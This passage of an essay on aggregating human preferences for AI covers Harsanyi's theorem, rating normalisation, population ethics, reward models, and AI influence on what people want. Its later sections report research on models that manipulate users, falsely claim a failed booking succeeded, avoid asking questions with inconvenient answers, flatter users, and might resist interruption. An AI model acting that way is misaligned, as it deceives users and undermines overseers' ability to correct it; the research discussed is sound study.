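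The theorem doesn't determine w and v. If both are 0.5, then x is 0.7. If w is 0.9 and v is 0.1, then x is 0.62, and the AI still satisfies every assumption while giving Ann nine times as much weight as Bob. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that his assumptions allow other value judgements to influence people's relative weights. Without an extra assumption, his original version even allowed negative weights. The theorem also applies to only one fixed set of preferences. If Bob's tastes change, it guarantees that some weighted sum fits the new preferences, but not that the old weights still apply.

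### Should an AI accept the assumptions?

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to Friendly AI. It recommends normalising everyone's utilities (putting them on a common scale) and then adding them. It says anyone who dislikes this had "better learn to like it", because any other method could lead the AI to make a choice that is worse for everybody.

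The post mainly argues against people who want the AI to value equality for its own sake. Suppose an AI subtracts the gap between two people's utilities from their total. It can give each of them 0.4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both would choose the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. But the AI would overrule them both, because it values the certain option at 0.8 and the coin toss at 0 (a total of 1 minus a gap of 1).

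An egalitarian could reply that the AI is right, since the coin toss is certain to leave someone with nothing. One commenter thought the post oversold its case because a person who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises. Freeman's respect and compassion coefficients can conflict with the same premise. Suppose a plan gives everyone an equal chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. Everyone would accept it, but an AI that multiplied each possible loss by ten would value it at (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5 per person and reject it.

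Another commenter raised a problem about fairness. One agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples, and if they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that is certain to make paperclips, or certain to make staples, leaves one agent worse off than fighting would. Tossing a coin gives each a 50% chance, which both would prefer to a fight. But an AI that obeys expected utility theory can't prefer a coin toss to both of its results, because the value of the toss lies between them. The designers could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. The commenter accepted that this would work but found it unsatisfying, because the resulting AI wouldn't itself value fairness.

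The case for keeping the weights constant is stronger. In a third commenter's example, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather cure breast cancer. Suppose the AI doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer and Bob's on prostate cancer, because each disease mainly affects that person's sex. The prostate cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the prostate cure even though both people prefer the breast cure.

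Real people don't satisfy Harsanyi's first assumption, as the experiments with bets and disease programmes showed. Harsanyi suggested using the preferences they would have with perfect information and careful reasoning instead, but this has the same difficulties as purification. The utilities also may not measure how well people's lives go. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a scale on which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. An AI that added these utilities would favour the equal split, although total well-being is the same. For this reason, the economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't by itself support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being. The objection matters less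 for the proposal, which aims to give people what they want, but adding up utilities still doesn't settle how much the AI should favour the worse off.

### Putting people on one scale

Several simple rules for comparing the residents look fair, but they lead to different uses of the site.

| Rule | Park | Housing | Factory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 0-to-1 numbers | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.50 | Park |
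| Divide each person's numbers by their standard deviation, then add | 4.35 | 4.45 | 1.22 | Housing |
| Add the 0-to-1 numbers with a weight of 1.2 for Ben | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.60 | Housing |
| Take the lowest number | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |

The standard deviation measures how far a person's numbers typically lie from their average. It is about 0.47 for Ana, 0.41 for Ben and 0.45 for Chloe. Ben's numbers are the least spread out, so dividing by the standard deviation increases his influence the most, and housing wins. Housing also wins on the original scale if Ben is given any weight above 1.1. Hibbard's concave function would narrow the park's lead over housing but not reverse it.

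The factory affects this result even though it comes last under both of the first two rules. If the town drops it and the AI recalculates the standard deviations for the two remaining options, each person's preferred option ends up exactly two standard deviations above the other. Ana and Chloe then outvote Ben, and the park wins. A developer who wanted housing, or an AI with its own reason to prefer it, could therefore gain by keeping a hopeless factory proposal on the list.

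Recalculating the scale for each decision can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the town votes on three proposals. Each benefits two residents by 1 and harms the third by 3, with a different resident harmed each time. With only two options, yes and no, rescaling makes every preference count equally, however strong it is, so all three proposals pass by two to one. Each resident gains 1 twice and loses 3 once, a net loss of 1. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* finds a similar fault when people who are unsure which moral theory is right normalise the theories' values to weigh them against each other. Scaling by variance, the square of the standard deviation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

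The AI could avoid this by fixing the scale once, over everything it might bring about. But people's influence on each decision would then depend on their most extreme hopes and fears, even unrelated ones. If Ana would value some remote possibility ten times as much as the park, the park is worth only 0.1 to her on the new scale. If the others' numbers stay the same, the park's total falls to 1.1 and housing wins easily. If Ana's hopes changed later, the AI would have to decide whether to change the scale too.

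### Looking for a scale in the facts

Perhaps psychology could show which scale is right. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. To add utilities, we need to compare differences, such as whether Ben gains more from housing than Ana loses. To help the worst off, we need to compare levels, such as whether Ana with housing is worse off than Ben with the park. The tie at 0 in the last row of the table means only that every option is somebody's worst, so we can't use it to compare levels. For example, Ben might be losing a convenient place to live, while Ana might be losing the last open ground where her children can play.

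Harsanyi thought that people compare others' satisfaction all the time, as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws that connect these causes with satisfaction, we could work out how satisfied anyone would be in any situation. We know very little about those laws, so our comparisons are often wrong, but he denied that this makes them meaningless. He was less confident about unusual pleasures. If people claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

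A capable AI might learn these laws much better than we have, but it would still need a unit of satisfaction that means the same for everyone. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Suppose Ana can perceive 20 such increases between her worst and best options, Ben 40 and Chloe 30. The park then scores 20 + 30 = 50 and housing 40 + 27 = 67.

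The number of steps is a fact about each person, if psychologists can measure it, but the AI must also assume that a step matters equally for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same increase in income. Ben would therefore have twice Ana's influence because he notices smaller changes in his own mood. They find similar assumptions in other methods. Measuring pleasure by hormone levels or the firing of neurons assumes that the same physical change always makes the same difference to well-being. Asking how many people's minor benefits are worth one person's major benefit assumes that benefits can be added across people, which is what the method was supposed to justify.

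Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a second argument by Harsanyi, which does produce equal weights. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in the town, with that person's tastes and character. If there are three residents, each counts for a third. But the observer has to compare being Ana with a park to being Ben with a flat, and those comparisons already put everyone on one scale.

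So facts about people don't determine a normalisation on their own. Each of these methods also needs a principle about what should count equally, and people can agree on the facts and still reject the principle. But facts can make the choice of principle less important. If every reasonable method gave Ben a weight between 2 and 5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the town could build the housing without deciding which method was best.

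### Who is counted

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. It warns that without this assumption, people, and possibly the AI, would have reasons to create, destroy or modify others to get a more favourable total. Hibbard's list of people alive at the start removes some of these reasons, but people not yet born count only as far as those on the list care about them. Most parents would want the AI to provide for their grandchildren, but fewer people would give up much for someone born in 500 years.

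If the AI counts future people directly, it has to choose between maximising their total utility and maximising their average utility. The two rules always agree when the number of people is constant, as Harsanyi notes, but can disagree badly when it changes. A thousand people with a utility of 0.8 each have a total of 800, while 100,000 people at 0.01 have a total of 1,000. An AI that maximised the total would therefore prefer an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living to a smaller one with much better lives. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.

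Maximising the average has a different problem, which is that it can favour creating one tortured person over creating 100 happy ones. If there are 100 people at 0.9, adding 100 more at 0.8 lowers the average to 0.85, but adding one person whose life is so painful that it counts as −1 lowers it only to about 0.88. Both examples treat 0 as the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The town's 0-to-1 scale doesn't show where that point is, because its 0 is just the worst option on a list.

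Participants on LessWrong have also asked why a Friendly AI should consult only humans. One answer is that only humans can reflect on their preferences, but that criterion would exclude babies, whom most people would include. An alternative is to count every creature that can feel, which might include ants. How much each creature counts then matters as much as which creatures are included. In a village with 1,000 people and 50,000 hens, counting each equally would let the hens' preferences decide nearly everything. If each hen counted for a fiftieth of a person, the two groups would have equal influence.

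Minds that run on computers would be even harder to include. If each one counted as a person, anyone who could make 10,000 copies of a mind that shared their preferences would gain 10,000 votes. Excluding these minds would remove the incentive to make copies for votes, but it would also ignore the preferences of minds that might be able to suffer.

### People who want to harm others

A weighted sum includes every preference, even a cruel one. One commenter on the same post suggested that a Friendly AI shouldn't leave anyone worse off than they would have been without it. Another replied that this would protect a kidnapper who gets much of his satisfaction from keeping a slave. Ordinary averaging doesn't reliably help the captive either. If two kidnappers rate captivity at 1 and freedom at 0, and the captive does the opposite, captivity wins by 2 to 1. Freedom would probably win if the scale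 accounted for how much the captive suffers, but enough kidnappers could outweigh her on any scale that gives each of them some positive weight.

The AI could ignore preferences for other people's suffering, which seems sensible but conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose two enemies are considering a duel. Each would gain 3 from injuring the other and lose 2 from his own injuries, so both want to fight. An AI that disregarded the pleasure of injuring someone would count only the losses and stop them. If it is right to stop them, then even unanimous preferences shouldn't always be followed, and the Pareto principle, which looks like the safest assumption in Harsanyi's theorem, has exceptions.

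### Is an average of human values worth having?

Some LessWrong participants doubted that it would be good to average human values at all. They argued that an average would include the values of many people who would deny women equal rights or punish homosexuality, and that these may be genuine values rather than mistakes that better information would correct.

A defender can answer that averaging, unlike majority voting, counts how strongly people feel. Suppose a ban on some religious practice would raise the utility of 90 people by 0.05 each and lower that of the other 10 by 0.6 each. The majority gains 4.5 in total and the minority loses 6, so the AI rejects the ban. But this protection depends on how the AI scales utilities. If it rescaled them so that each person's ranged from 0 to 1 on this decision alone, the ban would pass by 90 to 10. A majority that hated the practice enough would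 win on any of these scales.

Phil Goetz had a more unusual objection. In *averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, he treats a person's values as a network in which each link shows how far two values recommend the same behaviour, from −1 to 1. The internal conflict of the network is

IC = − Σ v_i · v_j · w_ij

where v_i and v_j are the strengths of two values, w_ij is the link between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose quiet streets and lively nightlife are complete opposites, with a link of −1. One resident gives quiet a strength of 1 and nightlife −1, and another does the reverse. Each has an internal conflict of −1, which is low. Their average has a strength of 0 for both values and an internal conflict of 0, which is higher. Goetz concluded that an AI might do better to adopt one coherent set of values than to mix several into an incoherent one.

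One critic replied with the example of a shopper who wants a loaf of bread that is both large and cheap. Large loaves usually cost more, so her values conflict. She should decide how much extra money a larger loaf is worth to her, which is what a utility function is for, rather than start preferring small loaves to feel more consistent. Another critic pointed out that each side in the abortion dispute may be coherent partly because it overlooks the other side's concerns. An average of the two would be more conflicted, but it would at least include concern for both the fetus and the woman.

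Goetz answered that moral values are often strict rules, such as "this is always wrong", which don't trade off against each other as smoothly as size and price. This is a fair point about averaging rules, but low conflict is a poor reason to choose a set of values, because a fanatic with one value has no internal conflict. The critics seem right that an AI should represent the people it serves, even when that makes its choices harder.

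### Impossibility theorems and uncertain objectives

Eckersley goes further than Goetz and argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that several plausible principles about populations can't all be true. One of them uses four principles:

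1. Adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse.
2. A large enough unequal population, with a few people very well off and many badly off, is no better than an equal population of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off than the many were.
3. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
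4. Some equal population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose the happy population in the fourth principle is 100 people at 0.9. Raising them to 0.95 and adding 10,000 people at 0.01 is no worse, by the first principle. Putting all 10,100 people at 0.02 is again no worse, by the second principle, if 10,000 is large enough. Raising them all to 0.03 is better, by the third. The last population is therefore better than the first, which contradicts the fourth principle.

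Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't remove the problem. If people compare the populations in pairs and accept each step, their preferences form a cycle, and any utility function the AI learns must contradict at least one of them. He therefore proposes making the AI's objective explicitly uncertain. It might rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others unranked, as people sometimes do. Leaving only one pair unranked doesn't break the cycle, because the other three steps, if they hold, already rank the last population above the first, so at least two comparisons must be uncertain.

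Alternatively, the AI can give each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking of the four populations contradicts at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities that each principle is wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In general, for a circle with k steps, the AI must give at least one principle that people find compelling a probability of 1/k or more of being wrong.

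This result applies only when the AI's choices affect who exists. With a fixed population, a weighted sum gives a consistent ranking, though people may not like it. Most large decisions affect who will be born, so the restriction is little help to the designers of a powerful AI.

Deciding what an uncertain AI should do is harder. If it maximises the probability-weighted sum of the possible utility functions, it behaves as if it had a single utility function, as in the dispute about deference. Eckersley suggests that it could instead choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best, or take the action most likely to be best only if that action leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He admits that none of the ways of handling gaps is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and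 that uncertain agents will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of goals. Neither conjecture has a proof. The second also depends on the decision rule, since an uncertain AI could still decide that it would learn more if people couldn't interrupt it.

### Pooling ratings in practice

Developers of chatbots already combine many people's preferences when they train on human ratings. The usual method assumes that every answer x has a single score r(x), and that a rater prefers x to y with probability

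P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

This is the noisy-choice model again, but each option has a single score shared by everybody. Training finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons together, usually without recording who made each one. A person who rates 1,000 pairs therefore has ten times the influence of someone who rates 100, even if nobody intended that.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the ratings but that the model never sees. Differences between raters are an important example. When people disagree and each pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons, the fitted scores rank the answers by how often each one wins on average, because the best scores make each answer's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share. This ranking is the same as the one given by the Borda count, a voting rule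 in which an option earns a point for every option that a voter ranks below it.

Suppose 51 raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 49 prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 51% of its comparisons. B beats A 49% of the time and always beats C, so it gets the highest average, 74.5%, although most raters like A best. B may well be a good compromise, but A would win if C, which nobody puts first, were removed. The 51 raters could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 49% and C's would rise to 50%, both below A's 51%. In the town, if Ben had a weight of 1.2, Chloe could similarly get her park by claiming to value housing at 0. An AI that consulted modelled people would have the same problem if the model correctly predicted that they would exaggerate.

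A reward model can even contradict a unanimous judgement. Suppose every rater compares answers of one, two and three pages, and thinks that two pages are best and one page is worst. Suppose also that the model's score depends only on length and has to change by the same amount with each extra page, so the two-page answer can't get the highest score. Raters prefer the longer answer in two of the three comparisons, including the one with the largest difference in length, so training makes the score increase with length. The model then scores three pages above two, although every rater prefers two. Real reward models are far more flexible, but the same thing can happen wherever they can't represent the pattern in people's judgements.

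Counting wins can also miss how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 51 people value one answer at 0.51 and another at 0.50, while 49 people value the first at 0 and the second at 1. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the first wins, although its average value is 0.26 and the second's is 0.745. Voting researchers call the ratio between the best possible average and the one a rule achieves its distortion, which is about 2.9 here.

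Noise in people's choices can reduce the distortion, because people who hardly care choose almost at random, while people with a strong preference are nearly consistent. If everyone in this example follows the noisy-choice model with β equal to 4, the second answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and training gives it the higher score. But this works only if β is similar for everyone. Otherwise, as with Ann and Ben's radio, an error in the model of how people choose gives some people too much weight and others too little.

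## How the AI can change the preferences it is learning

An AI that acts in the world will affect what people want. This adds to the problems of inference, context and weighting, which would arise even without that effect. An AI that is scored on how well it satisfies people also has a reason to change what they want, known as an influence incentive. Hibbard later recognised this problem in his 2001 design.

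### Making people want what is easy to provide

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tries to build an AI that does what he wants. Its utility function comes out like this:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

At first the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. The AI would score 20 by making X for him. It would score 60 by altering him so that he strongly wants Y, and then making Y. Yudkowsky suggested that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. Under this function, the programmer's original wish is just another fact about the world that the AI can change.

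He didn't think designers could repair this with extra rules. Suppose they score every satisfied desire at 20, however strong it is. If the AI has a 70% chance of producing X and a 99% chance of producing Y, X is worth 14 and Y is worth 19.8, so it still gains by getting the programmer to want Y instead of X. If they forbid it to modify the programmer at all, it can't talk to him, because conversation modifies people. If they forbid only particular ways of modifying him, it has a reason to look for others.

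Yudkowsky traced the fault to the way this AI judges the future. People don't consider a future good just because, in that future, they want something and have it. If they did, they would ask someone to make them want something easy to get. One commenter replied that ascetics do roughly this when they train themselves to live simply, and that many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another answered that such people change only their means and keep their deeper aims. This seems right about the pill, since someone who takes it to improve her health has judged the change by preferences she already had. The AI in the example never consults the programmer's original preferences about the change.

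### A question that stays fixed

Yudkowsky compared two calculators to explain what the AI should do instead. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, so only 5 is correct. The second works out what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct, even 900.

An AI that aims at whatever people will want resembles the second calculator, because its own actions help determine the answer. Yudkowsky thought that people resemble the first calculator. When they wonder what they should do, they are asking how to keep their friends from harm, how everyone could have more fun, and perhaps many other things. Changing their minds wouldn't change the answer. He concluded that the AI's target must also be a fixed question. But people can't write that question out, just as a calculator can't inspect its own transistors. The AI would have to find it by studying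 people, and he was still working out how.

The second calculator also follows the same procedure every time, so a fixed procedure answers the moving-target objection only if it measures something other than its own effects.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked where the fixed question comes from. He wondered whether it is about what a person would want if she had heard all the best arguments, and whether it must refer to a particular time. If her preferences change later, either "should" meant something different to her before the change, or she was mistaken at one of the two times. He gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

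Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to arguments. On this view, a person's question is a starting state that contains rules for its own revision. Mary makes moral progress if she changes in a way that those rules allow, but an AI that reprograms her brain harms her. So the question does have a date, in that it starts from the person as she is at some point.

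It is harder to say which changes the rules allow. Yudkowsky approved of learning a new fact but not of being drugged. Another commenter pointed out that he would also distrust an AI that changed his mind using only facts. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, because a very capable AI could search an enormous number of sequences of arguments, and people's conclusions might depend on the order in which they heard them. Ord had a related worry about chains of approval. Mary might approve today of the preferences she would have next year, and next year approve of the ones she would have the year after, even though she would reject those today. An AI could perhaps change her preferences a great deal through steps that she approved one at a time.

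A later commenter thought Yudkowsky had dismissed repairs too quickly, because designers could define human values by what happened before anyone switched the AI on, which the AI can't change. Hibbard's repair, in which people as they are now rate the future, relies on the same idea.

### Choosing which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a learning process has this kind of protection. They studied agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. A learning process ρ is a rule that takes a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right reward function.

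One example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who pursues it, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who pursues it. The child always does what the chosen parent says, but whether this rule is safe depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of learning process |
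|---|---|
| The same thing, with an even chance of "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each has a separate even chance of "banker" or "doctor" | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the first case, the right career is already a fact about the child's world, and either parent can reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. In simplified notation, it satisfies

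P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment and the sum runs over all of them. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they can't affect which reward function goes with each μ.

In the third case, the child chooses a career by choosing a parent, and learns nothing. A learning process is riggable if the agent can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Here that average is entirely "banker" if the child asks the mother and entirely "doctor" if the child asks the father.

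The second case lies between these. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, and the process is unriggable. But in a family where the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career, and no earlier fact makes either answer the right one.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

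Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that has the same average reward function after every complete history, so an agent would behave the same way with either. But the substitute may contain very odd reward functions. In the second case, if both parents would say "banker", the substitute's reward function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, although neither parent would say anything against medicine. So the theorem doesn't show that the original process learns the right thing.

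Riggable processes have a more surprising fault. Suppose the parents would certainly disagree, as in the third case, and asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right.

| Action | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Score the child uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9, as a banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1, as a doctor |

Asking the father is better by 1 point on both objectives. The child asks the mother anyway, because each action changes the objective that the child will use to judge it, and 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse on every candidate objective. An agent with a riggable process won't always make such a choice, but for every riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

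They also trained simulated robots on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step lowered the score by 0.1, and they stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the robot with the riggable process walked to her before collecting the money, although it could already predict her answer. It scored 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.

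When both parents were certain to say "doctor", this robot avoided them. Because it hadn't asked, its rule still gave each career a probability of one half, so it took the money and valued the result at 4.9. Under the doctor objective, which was the right one, the result was worth −0.1. This is troubling because an AI that is supposed to consult people might avoid asking questions when it expects inconvenient answers.

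### Preferences in an envelope

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the AI's objective on something it can't affect. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what was written. But if we tell it to use what the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. We could instead tell it to use what someone would have written by then if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from this about what the other message would have been.

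The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the right reward function is the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. In the simulations, the default policy was to walk to the mother, and robots using this version neither visited her unnecessarily nor avoided the truth.

An envelope from the past would hold people to their old preferences. The imagined envelope is more flexible, because people in a world without the AI would also have changed their minds. But it works only if there is a fact about what they would have wanted in that world. There probably is one about which music a man would have liked next week. After thirty years with a powerful AI, comparing the two worlds would be much less useful. People in the imagined world would have no opinion about medicines or pastimes that the AI had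 invented, and many people in the real world wouldn't exist in the imagined one, because their parents would never have met.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Many of them would also want people to be able to correct the AI later, but the AI might manipulate any channel for correction.

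### Flattery in practice

Current AI systems already provide some evidence of this influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted support for them, and to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. In another setting, users who were unsure about something like smoking enjoyed it if they tried it and then gave the model higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of making the programmer want Y.

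When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the model learned to identify them from background details and encouraged their bad habits while treating the others properly. Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent this. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The simulated users were language models, and some were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

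Experiments with real people have found a milder version of this effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on online posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward it for changing people's judgement. This can happen without the AI planning it, because training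 strengthens whatever behaviour people rate highly.

Other studies have found a similar liking for flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated the most flattering AI 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. An AI designed only to be the assistant most people prefer would therefore flatter them.

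Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks and directly measured a changing preference. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. The effects were small, but they came from one conversation every other day with an AI that remembered nothing from earlier sessions.

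A system that remembered its users might have more influence over them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, supports learning what each individual wants, but warns that the same knowledge would help a system manipulate that person. A company's system could gradually move people towards commercially useful preferences and then appear to serve their own wishes, which the paper calls "preference laundering". The paper cites no measurement of this effect.

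### How persuasive AI can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people when instructed to, whereas the studies of flattery measured a side effect. In 18,978 text conversations, people discussed political issues or charitable giving with an AI or a human, without being told which. In the political conversations, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, they rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after spending about eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said.

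In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years raised donations by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

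The AI's effect had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and their conversation partners were strangers.

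It isn't clear how much of this was a change in preferences. A woman who supports a new railway after an AI tells her it would shorten her journey may have wanted a shorter journey all along. In that case the AI has changed her beliefs, and if the claim is true, it has helped her get what she wants. If the claim is false, her support is a poor guide to her preferences, and an AI that counts the railway as satisfying them is partly relying on its own mistake. The results show that one conversation can change the answers people give, which is a problem for an AI that learns from those answers. They don't show that it can change people's deeper aims, or what years of daily conversation would do.

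### Governing how preferences form

The envelope depends on preferences that exist independently of the AI, but people work out many of their preferences by trying things. Suppose a woman starts composing songs with an AI program. At first, she may have no preference between writing her own melodies and arranging the program's, so there would be no preference for the program to discover. Its first few suggestions may then affect which she comes to prefer.

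Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that such influence is normal and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Like earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, their model makes preferences part of the state that the AI's actions affect:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

At time t, the world is in state x_t, and a person has preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t. The AI takes action a_t, and m_t is the way the system presents information and choices, which its designers control. Together, these five variables determine the probabilities of the state of the world, her preferences and her beliefs at the next step. Her preferences θ_t have several layers, from immediate wants and practical goals to her sense of who she is and her most general values.

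The AI tries to improve its estimate of her well-being over the whole period, within five constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence:** the layers of her preferences don't conflict too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she doesn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay close enough to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
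- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't become less accurate on average.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The fourth constraint would rule out winning her over with a stream of false claims. The second offers little protection alone, because the AI can influence the person who looks back. Yudkowsky's programmer, once he strongly wants iron atoms, would be delighted with the result. Most of the protection against manipulation therefore has to come from the third, which Kanwal and Tran write as

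Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Here Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline policy. B limits its total over the period, and δ_max limits its value at any one time.

Suppose we score a woman's liking for long books from 0 to 1, and it would stay at 0.6 under the baseline. An AI that recommends short videos lowers it to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in successive months. The distances from the baseline are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so a limit of 0.5 would forbid this. But if another AI helps her enjoy long books more, and her score rises to 0.8 and stays there, this adds 0.2 every month and breaks the same limit in the third month. Like Hibbard's test for tampering, the rule penalises lasting changes she might welcome.

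It can also miss large changes, because it compares averages. An AI policy with an even chance of raising her score to 0.9 or lowering it to 0.3 leaves the average at 0.6, so the distance is zero. The chess-playing agent exploited the same weakness when it swapped its rewards without changing their average. Designers could avoid this by comparing the probabilities of all the possible preferences instead of the averages.

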